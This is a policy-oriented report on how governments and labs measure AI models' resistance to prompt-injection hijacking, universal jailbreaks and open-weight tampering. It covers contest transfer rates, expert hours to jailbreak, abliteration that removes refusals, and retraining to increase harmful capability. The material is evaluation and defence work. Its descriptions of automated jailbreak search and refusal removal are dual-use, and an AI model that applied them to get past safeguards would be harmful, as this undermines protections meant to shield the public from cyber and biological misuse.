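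Dziemian and colleagues seem to go too far in describing their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single attack. Their reason is that the contestants knew so much. That knowledge does raise the rates, but averaging over beginners and failed drafts lowers them, and a criminal group might work harder than people competing for a share of $40,000. The contest also ran without the developers' filters, and most models ran without their step-by-step reasoning. A deployed agent could therefore be harder or easier to hijack than the contest suggests.

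### Which attacks belong in a test set

After the contest, the organisers picked 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for each pair of model and scenario, and ran each one once against every model. Attacks that had worked on robust models transferred to weaker ones far more often than the reverse. Of the 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the other models. Of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker open-weight model, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

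A test set is therefore weaker if people built it by attacking weaker models. Of the 2,679 attacks, 344 were developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 against Opus 4.5, because contestants beat Gemini more often. Opus 4.5 yielded to 2.5% of the set, or about 67 attacks. At least half of the 44 developed against it worked on it again, so those 44 accounted for at least a third of its failures despite being under 2% of the set. Adding more attacks developed against weak models would have improved Opus 4.5's score without making it any safer.

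To limit misuse, the organisers released only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen3 VL but on none of the closed models. Because of this selection, attacks from the public set should have a success rate close to zero against any closed model from the contest.

Attacks that succeed against robust models make a better and much shorter test set, but they may not cover every weakness. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attack sequences. Those that had succeeded against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had succeeded against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. The Gray Swan contest showed a similar pattern. The sequences that had succeeded against Opus 4.6 did not fit it. Opus had the lowest overall failure rate of the three models, yet these sequences worked on GPT-5.4 in only 5 of 36 trials and on Gemini in 3 of 36.

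Those last two figures come from only 12 sequences, but a plausible explanation is that models have different weaknesses, so an attack that exploits one model's weakness is less likely to work on another. In a larger repeat of one task, Opus revealed a password from its context in 30 of 60 contests, compared with six for GPT-5.4 and three for Gemini. In another, which tested whether the model would accept forged authority, Gemini failed 26 times out of 60, GPT-5.4 once and Opus never. Test builders should probably collect attacks from several robust models made by different developers. They should still attack the new model directly, because if it is more robust than all its predecessors, the most useful attacks for testing it may not exist yet.

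The size of a set of attacks is a poor guide to its quality. In the Gray Swan data, 63 nearly identical attacks worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. The organisers removed exact duplicates, but that would not catch variants like these. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection may repeat one attack many times.

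### Knowledge, feedback and prizes

Testers also have to decide how much to tell the attacker about the defences. Nasr and colleagues measured how much this matters for one defence, which relies on a hidden second run of the agent. Their search succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about the defence and 95% with a full description of it. They recommend telling human testers everything about the defences. This is sensible for a government, since secrets leak and a defence that depends on attackers' ignorance may then fail all at once. Secrecy added little protection in this case, though, because the search usually succeeded without the description.

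Feedback may matter more. Hiding the history reduced the attackers' wins from 13 to zero in the experiment by Jain and colleagues. Testers can also give attackers more feedback than they would really have. When testing the filters, Nasr and colleagues gave their program the filter's confidence score, which a real attacker would seldom see. Someone who plants text on a web page may never learn what a stranger's agent did with it. But an attacker who can buy or download the same agent can practice on it privately and get nearly all the feedback that the contestants had.

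Prizes attract attackers and also influence what they work on. The contest by Nasr and colleagues gave more points for shorter attacks and $200 for the shortest successful one in each challenge, so participants had a reason to continue after their first success. A government that wants to find the hardest-to-find weaknesses could instead offer the largest prize for beating a model that nobody has beaten yet.

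### Cost and repeatability

Critics can fairly object that contests are expensive and cannot be repeated exactly, but the expense looks bearable. Gray Swan's prizes come to about $4.60 per successful attack, although that leaves out staff, software and the cost of running the models. Automated contests need no prizes. Jain and colleagues ran 945 of them, using roughly 26,000 calls to the models and 104 hours of combined running time.

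Repeatability is a more serious problem. A different crowd would have produced different rates, and contestants could choose which models and scenarios to attack. Any laboratory can rerun stored attacks on any model, but the results vary because models respond partly at random. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful sequences against the same model, 67% of the trials succeeded. Stored attacks also become less useful once developers have seen them, because developers can then train against them. Each developer in the Gray Swan contest received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models.

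A stored set of attacks is still useful. If an old attack works on a new model, the tester has found a real weakness with little effort, but if the model resists them all, the tester has learned little, as CAISI's 11% result showed. CAISI and UK AISI received the full data from the contest, including attacks on closed models that rival developers have not seen. They could use these attacks to check whether a developer has fixed the underlying weakness or only trained its model on the examples it received. CAISI plans to use the data to improve its own security measurements, according to *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. It has so far set no required level of resistance to hijacking. In January 2026 it was still asking the public for evidence on agent security to inform its methods (Federal Register, 2026).

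The contest has to be repeated to cover new models and new attacks. Dziemian and colleagues say they will try to provide updates every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models. Gray Swan's *Latest News* dates the results of an earlier contest with UK AISI to May 2025, ten months before these, so quarterly updates would be much more frequent. If the models, scenarios and contestants all change each time, a lower attack success rate will not show that agents have become safer. The organisers could keep a few old models and scenarios in every round to make the results easier to compare. An old open-weight model doesn't change, so if contestants beat it more often than before, they have improved, and the organisers can judge the newer models' scores against that.

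## UK tests of model safeguards: measuring the attacker's effort

A universal jailbreak is one method that gets past a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. Someone who has one doesn't need to find a new method for each request, and can share it with others. UK AISI's red team searches for universal jailbreaks by posing as attackers, with the developers' cooperation. By December 2025 it had found one in every system it had tested, so reporting only whether one exists would give every developer the same result.

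The institute therefore also reports how long its experts needed. It fixes a high success rate and measures the budget, in this case time, at which its team first reached it. This measure can distinguish a model that anyone could misuse quickly from one that would take a specialist a full working day. It can also show whether a developer's new defences made the model harder to misuse.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

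UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares the safeguards of two unnamed systems that leading developers released six months apart. Both tests used requests for help with biological misuse. Getting past the first system's safeguards took an expert 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The second system took more than seven hours, a roughly 40-fold rise in effort, because the team had to develop a new method. The institute attributes such progress to extra layers of defence, including better safety training, real-time monitoring, and more work on finding and fixing jailbreaks.

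The two times aren't quite comparable, because the ten minutes were spent finding and applying an existing attack, while the seven hours included inventing one. If the first developer had blocked the public method, a successful attack on its model might also have taken hours, so part of the 40-fold rise may reflect a fairly simple fix.

The comparison also covers only two of the more than 30 models the institute had studied by then, and it concerns biological misuse, which is among the best-defended areas. The institute expects a novice would need far longer than its experts. It also cautions that a model's compliance may be a poor guide to risk, since a novice may be unable to use the answer.

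Other safeguards were much weaker. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, puts the time needed to break them at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content (Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*). Some recent systems could still be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, and some malicious requests worked without a jailbreak. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public contest, scores on a standard capability benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much a developer spends on building and testing them.

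### Results in 2026

The institute's 2026 results mostly concern cyber misuse. In April it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that it also worked in multi-turn conversations where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version.

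GPT-5.6 followed in July. The security vendor Penligent, summarising OpenAI's system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), writes that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and apparently did not reduce the model's skill. OpenAI fixed the attacks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

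The six hours for GPT-5.5 appears to be the latest precise time AISI has published, as its list of red-team posts up to 23 November 2026 has no newer one. Comparing it with the earlier seven hours doesn't show whether safeguards have stopped improving, because one figure is for cyber misuse and the other for biology. But in mid-2026 AISI was still finding universal jailbreaks in leading models within a working day.

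Safeguards can also get worse from one version to the next. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI changed how readily its GPT-6.2 models refuse high-risk requests after it saw their resistance to jailbreaks decline. The time needed to break one model's safeguards is therefore weak evidence about the time needed for its successor's.

All of this testing depends on the developers' consent, because UK AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). A developer with weak safeguards can decline, so the published results may come disproportionately from firms that expected to do well.

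### What an unsuccessful search proves

Suppose that the institute one day searches for a universal jailbreak and finds none. How reassuring that is depends on how long the team searched. Assume that the team finds universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour, so that the mean time to find one is 1/λ hours. The probability of finding nothing in T hours is then

e^(−λT).

The 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which a search of that length would fail only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives

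λ = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T.

After 40 hours without success, the discovery rate could still be as high as 3/40, or 0.075 per hour, which corresponds to a mean discovery time of about 13 hours. A developer could therefore truthfully advertise 40 hours of unsuccessful expert testing for a model that a similar expert would break, on average, in less than two working days.

In general, a failed search of T hours supports a claim that the mean time is at least T/3. Claiming a mean of at least 40 hours therefore takes 120 hours of failed searching, and claiming at least 1,000 hours takes 3,000, which is more than a year and a half of full-time work for one person. Several experts can share the hours, but the search soon becomes expensive.

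The time a successful search takes is also an imprecise measure of difficulty, because it depends partly on luck. On the same assumption, if one system is r times as hard to break as another, the chance that it takes at least k times as long in a single pair of searches is r/(r + k). The two times in the Trends Report, ten minutes and seven hours, differ by a factor of 42. If the systems were equally hard to break, the second would take at least 42 times as long only about 2% of the time (1/43), so it was probably harder. But if it were only 10 times as hard, the chance would still be 19% (10/52). If each time came from a single search, "40-fold" is a very rough estimate, and searches by several separate teams would improve it a good deal.

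The assumption of a constant rate can be wrong, because a team may speed up as it learns how the system behaves or slow down after using up its best ideas in the first week. The bound also applies only to that team and its methods. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, attacked a small model protected by a classifier, a second model that screens requests and replies. One automated attack succeeded 74% of the time without the classifier and 3% with it. Another kind of attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, got past the classifier 19% of the time. The models were old and weak, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Still, a test using only the first attack would have greatly overstated the classifier's protection against the second.

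### How long a jailbreak keeps working

The effort needed for sustained misuse depends on how long a jailbreak keeps working, as well as how long it takes to find. If a jailbreak costs $2,000 to find and works for 20 days, each day of use costs the attacker $100. If the developer fixes it after one day, that day of use costs $2,000. The safeguard is equally hard to break in both cases, but sustained misuse is 20 times as expensive in the second.

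A persistent attacker will look for a new method whenever the old one stops working. If each search takes a days and each method then works for d days, the attacker has a working jailbreak for a share of the time equal to

d/(a + d).

With one day of searching and 20 days of use, the share is 20/21, or about 95%. It falls to 50% if the developer repairs the weakness in one day. Making the search 20 times as long would also lower it to 50%, because only the ratio of d to a matters. A developer that can't make its model much harder to break may still be able to repair weaknesses much faster.

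Fast repair helps less against attackers who need only one answer, or who collect several methods before using the first. Cyber misuse often takes many sessions, so repair time probably matters more there than for a single question about a pathogen.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside test of the model's biological safeguards before release, and gives dates for a repair. The testers received access on 26 October. They found that a version with its outer filters switched off rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, though versions with the full safeguards refused them throughout. They delivered preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. The updated model refused every such request, even without the filters. The repair took at most a week, and the public never had the weaker version.

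Repair after release can be much more disruptive. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the US government restricted it three days later because of a jailbreak for cyber misuse. Users worldwide regained access on 1 July, after Anthropic dealt with the problem, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Restricting a model can stop misuse before a repair is ready, but it also cuts off legitimate users.

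A developer also has to learn that a jailbreak exists. Testers report what they find, and UK AISI says its joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. Criminals have every reason to keep their jailbreaks secret. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests again, and uses automated systems to look for unsafe patterns across conversations. Those automated systems matter a great deal because fixing reported jailbreaks does nothing about the ones that nobody reports.

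Detection and repair therefore belong in the evaluation. With the developer's general consent, a government team could use a new jailbreak from ordinary accounts without announcing it, and record how long the developer takes to notice. It could then report the method, time the repair, and try variations on the old attack to see whether the developer fixed the weakness or only blocked one wording. The plan has to include this last step, because in the GPT-5.5 case the institute never got to check the final repair. The team should also measure how many harmless requests the repaired model refuses. OpenAI says the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones, and admits they can get in the way of legitimate users.

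### What hours of expert work leave out

Only the first attacker has to pay to discover a jailbreak. If 50 people split the cost of the $2,000 method, each pays $40, and anyone who finds it posted online pays nothing. UK AISI's 10-minute result already reflects this, because somebody else had found the weakness and published it. The first discovery also comes sooner when many people search at once. If one team needs 40 hours on average to find a jailbreak, the first of 100 equally good teams working independently will find one after 24 minutes on average.

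Programs can do much of the searching for jailbreaks. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the red team using a program to send thousands of prompts to a model that had refused a dangerous request, until it answered. Developers automate the search too. OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. If a program runs overnight, six hours of expert time may produce much more searching than it did a year earlier. A report of expert hours should therefore also give the number of queries and the cost of computation. Otherwise, a fall in expert hours could reflect either weaker safeguards or better tools.

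An attacker can also avoid the best defences. The time it takes to break a model's safeguards against biological misuse is a poor guide to its safeguards against fraud or malware, and no guide to a rival's model. Some attackers will turn to open-weight models, whose safeguards the developer cannot enforce. The Trends Report put the gap in ability between open and closed models at four to eight months. AISI therefore values strong safeguards on the leading models for the delay they provide. It calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", in which defenders can prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available.

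### A test against attacks that are easy to find

The research organisation FAR.AI took a different approach in the summer of 2026, using a fixed set of attacks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations and another 500 assembled by an experienced red-teamer. Apart from sending a scripted follow-up, none of these attacks changed in response to the model's replies.

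The requests covered five areas of harm (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber), with 72 requests in each. Early rounds on a few requests eliminated most combinations. The team counted a combination as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of all 72 requests in one area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert |
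|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

With FAR.AI's tools, a random search cost about $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team did not check whether the models' answers were accurate.

The true counts may be higher, because the automated grader missed about 24% of the successes that people had identified, and a third of those in biology. If those misses were spread evenly across requests, a biological jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% mark. These misses may partly explain why the random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models.

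Like a failed search by experts, the zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't prove that no universal jailbreak exists. After 1,000 randomly chosen combinations fail, the 95% upper bound on the share that work is about 0.3%, which could still be 300,000 of the 100 million combinations. Timm and colleagues estimate that an attacker searching FAR.AI's collection at random would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak in these models, if one exists. But UK AISI's experts, who could revise their attacks, had needed only hours to break the version of GPT-5.6 they tested before its launch. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, a few months after UK AISI had broken it in six hours.

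These results are compatible because the two tests measure different things. FAR.AI's test shows whether a developer has protected its model against methods that are already easy to obtain, while UK AISI's shows how much skilled work an attacker who can adapt needs to get past the safeguards. OpenAI could have protected its model against the public methods but not against new ones. Before FAR.AI ran its test, OpenAI had also fixed the attacks UK AISI reported.

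FAR.AI turned its test into a Minimal Standard, which requires that no known or easily discovered version of these attacks can reliably produce harmful help in the five areas. Timm and colleagues say that meeting it does not make a model secure. Failing it is more informative, because other developers already use publicly described defences that would have prevented the failure. A government could run such a test first, at little cost, and have its experts test only the models that pass.

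Developers can train against this test, as they can against stored hijacking attacks, and FAR.AI gave them the full report before publication so that they could fix the weaknesses. The test has so many combinations that it is hard to memorise, though all of them come from the same 67 parts. FAR.AI plans to revise the collection as attacks change and to release a later version that includes attacks that respond to the model.

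## Assessments of open-weight models: adversaries who change the model

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can no longer fix a safeguard, close an account or withdraw the model, and the refusal training that remains is often easy to reverse, as UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out. Before releasing the parameters of its GLM-5.3 model, the Chinese developer Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people would change or use them, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

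A test of the released model therefore covers only one version an adversary could use. Removing the model's refusals is usually the cheapest change. One method, abliteration, edits the parameters to erase the internal signal that leads to a refusal. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the price of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. An adversary can also give the model a browser or hacking software, train it further on the harmful task, or pay for it to work longer on each attempt.

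### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI tried to measure the effect of such changes before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that a rigorous test should include the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify a model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company did this.

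The team assumed an adversary who could not build a comparable model from scratch but had technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and computing time worth at least a million dollars. To imitate this adversary, the team used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the behaviour the trainer wants, on the same software that OpenAI uses for its own models.

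The team first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with a little tuning the model did as well as before on general benchmarks. For biology, the team then trained it to search the web and to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, including some that another model had inserted. For cyber, the team trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges (practice hacking puzzles) with a command line and a browser, and blocked websites that held the solutions.

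On one set of questions about making biological weapons, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The retrained model scored above the human expert baseline of 20%.

The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both areas. For biology, the team used a version of o3 without refusals. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of four in-house tests and lower on the other three. The retrained model generally scored higher than the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, though on most tests at least one of them came close to gpt-oss even before the retraining.

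Retraining hardly improved the cyber scores. The original model had never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and it seldom found anything useful online. It failed mostly because it used time and tools poorly or stopped too soon. In the simulated networks, neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed an attack without hints.

OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that it might add a little to the biological abilities available in open-weight models but did not substantially advance them. OpenAI was testing its own product, and an outside team might have tried harder to get a worrying result. Wallace and colleagues list several possible shortcomings in their work, such as simple agent software and training data without real, previously unknown software flaws. They also didn't retrain the rival open-weight models. That probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous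 by comparison than it was, so it does not explain the reassuring result.

Comparing each release with existing models can let risk build up over time. If a release is acceptable whenever it adds no more than three points to the best open-weight score, ten releases in a row can add 30 points and each will pass. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and recommend judging the absolute level of risk as well.

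The cyber result is also dated. General weaknesses as an agent limited gpt-oss in 2025, and newer open-weight models have far fewer of them. Specialist training may improve a model more if it already uses its time and tools well, but this would need to be tested.

### Government assessments, 2025 to 2026

A government doesn't need the developer's consent to test an open-weight model. CAISI, whose mandate includes assessing the models of US adversaries, downloads the parameters and runs the models on servers it controls. It could also retrain them, but its published assessments have mostly covered the models as released.

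The first large assessment, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. According to GovConExec, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that in jailbreaking tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. That difference matters to a company choosing a model for its customers. But an adversary who can download the parameters can remove the refusals, which makes DeepSeek's rate effectively 100%. Any refusals that gpt-oss contributed to the American figure can be removed in the same way.

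CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. In two of its benchmarks, it allowed the model up to a million tokens for each hacking or programming task. Text that the agent reread counted toward this limit at a small fraction of its length. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own results put it about two months behind. CAISI had fixed its set of benchmarks in advance, and some of them were not public. The choice of benchmarks probably explains much of the difference, and a developer that reports its own results can choose benchmarks on which its model does well.

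CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, had about the same cyber ability as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%. Each model could send up to 300 messages per task.

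GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how CAISI asked. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, and the best of 30 public jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But when CAISI ran it as an agent on ten ExploitBench tasks, it never refused. CAISI also tried to hijack it, first with 31 public attacks, none of which worked, and then with a program that tailors its attacks to the model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of those attempts than other open-weight models did, but fewer than the closed American models. The hijacking results are useful to a business that runs GLM-5.2 as an agent, but they are of little use for assessing an adversary who downloads it to attack somebody else.

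CAISI says it tested no version with the refusals removed, and it calls its misuse results a lower bound. This probably makes little difference for cyber, since the model cooperated anyway. It matters more for biology, where GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often than American models but still declined some. CAISI also scored those answers for compliance and detail, not for accuracy. The results therefore don't show how much biological help an altered GLM-5.2 could give.

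UK AISI separately tested the same model and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It used 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, as well as simulated company networks, with up to 100 million tokens per run. On the short tasks, it also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6. The agreement is reassuring because CAISI has a stake in the results. The US commerce secretary presented CAISI's DeepSeek results as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". UK AISI did no special work to draw out the open-weight models' abilities and thinks it slightly underestimated them. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

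UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before the date by which Moonshot had promised to release the parameters. It covered only cyber capabilities and used only part of the usual set of tests. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. It never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any program on the target, while the best models reached it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. In The Last Ones, a simulated attack of 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average with 100 million tokens, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop any of this, and the assessment does not mention any altered version of the model.

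GLM-5.3 had the most dangerous skills within two months of those results, which had suggested that open-weight models were still some way from them. CAISI assessed the model on 17 September, and Anthropic published a study twelve days later. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) quotes CAISI's finding that it was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In Anthropic's own tests, according to Vonk, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 ExploitBench attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that is not statistically significant with so few successes.

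Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in showing that open ones are dangerous, but a third government body, Japan's AI Safety Institute, has also reported a large advance. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) describes tests in which the institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

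The newest assessment, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the old ones. The institute switched off Mythos 5's safeguards and ran Kimi as released (Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*). It did not jailbreak or modify Kimi, because Kimi refused nothing. On the easiest network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten runs and Mythos 5 in two (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Neither completed the attack on the hardest network. Ten runs are too few to rank the models, because a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% could plausibly produce three successes.

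So testers have had little need to remove refusals to measure cyber skills. But OpenAI's method also involved training the model to be better at the harmful task, and CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, the Kimi assessments and UK AISI's July study describe no attempt at such training. At a million dollars of computing per model, a government that tested four models a year would spend $4 million. It could start with the much cheaper step of removing refusals before the biology tests.

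### Scores over a range of budgets

A single score depends on the token budget the tester chose. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, while Opus went further. A test that ended at that point would have ranked the two models equal. An adversary with a small token budget would get about the same result from either model, but one with a large budget would do better with Opus. Plotting steps completed against tokens used shows both the early tie and the later gap.

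Curves also make it easier to compare generations of models. In a cyber-range study by UK AISI, the average number of steps completed with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 to 9.8 across successive generations. The token budget was the same throughout, so the increase came from better models. Such curves also show how many fewer tokens a newer model needs to reach a given step.

However, attackers are more likely to be limited by money than by tokens. UK AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore buy about 71 runs with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. If each run had a 3% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 71 independent runs would succeed is 1 − 0.97⁷¹, or about 88%. But if the model lacks a skill that the attack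 requires, every run will fail. Testers can tell these cases apart only by making enough runs, because ten runs will usually all fail even when each has a 3% chance of success.

Averages can also hide the result that matters to an attacker. Kimi K3 stopped at step 17 on average but completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs. If its true success rate were 10%, an attacker would need 22 independent runs for a 90% chance of at least one success. Whether an attacker can make that many attempts depends on the target. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per problem to solve 75% of their professional-level puzzles. They thought this was feasible for a group privately searching published code for flaws, but would deter attacks on a live system, where each failure risks discovery.

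For an open-weight model, the budget also has to include the cost of altering it. Suppose that the alteration costs F dollars, a run costs c and succeeds with probability p, and the adversary wants n successes. The average cost per success is then

F/n + c/p.

If F is $1,200, c is $46 and p is 0.1, a single success costs $1,200 + $460 = $1,660, but each of 100 successes costs $472. Spread over 100 successes, a million-dollar retraining adds $10,000 to the cost of each. As with a published jailbreak, later users pay nothing for the alteration once someone else has paid for it, so a tester should not dismiss an expensive alteration on the grounds that most misusers couldn't afford it.

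Small choices by the tester also change the curve. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 on mathematics were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt the developer recommended. A useful report would give separate curves for the model as released, the model with its refusals removed, and the model retrained at a stated cost, with each curve shown in both tokens and dollars. Policymakers could then find the curve that matches the adversary they worry about. The EU code of practice addresses how much of this work a developer has to do.

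### Distillation by rival developers

Rival developers can respond to a closed model by distilling it. The model's safeguards against harmful requests will not stop them from collecting millions of harmless answers to train on. Distillation may also let them reach a given ability with less training compute than lawmakers assumed when they set a legal threshold.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in talks with the US in July, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models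 to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). In the same article, an unnamed US official says Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The public evidence doesn't settle this. The headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026) suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was weak at building attacks. That is plausible, because a closed model that refuses to write attack code gives a rival few examples to copy. But GLM-5.3 then came close to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected defenders, so Z.ai presumably had little chance to train on its outputs. GLM-5.3 could have learned from other strong models, such as GPT-5.5, but Z.ai's own training must also have contributed.

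In a small experiment in OpenAI's worst-case study, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on successful solutions that a forerunner of o3 had produced for hacking puzzles, and its score rose by no more than four points. They used only a few hundred puzzles, so the result is weak evidence about what a campaign that collects millions of outputs could achieve. Governments could extend the experiment by training an open-weight model on increasing numbers of a new closed model's outputs and plotting how the open-weight model's dangerous abilities grow. If they grow quickly, limits on bulk access to the closed model would be very useful.

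### How much time a restriction buys

When a developer or a government restricts a dangerous closed model, the protection lasts until somebody releases an open-weight model with the same ability. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber ability. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated a gap of about three months in general ability in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

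| Measured by | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |

These figures don't form a trend, because each comes from different models and benchmarks. UK AISI's series is more consistent. It found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months in July 2026. By December it thought the gap had broadly held. The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on UK AISI's short tasks but nearly seven on the simulated networks, where the institute had fewer tests and less confidence.

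Two recent cases are consistent with open-weight models trailing closed ones by about five months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3's parameters were public by early September. Martin reports that in June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. By November anyone in the world could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performs about as well as June's Mythos 5 on the UK's simulated networks and costs about $42 per successful attack.

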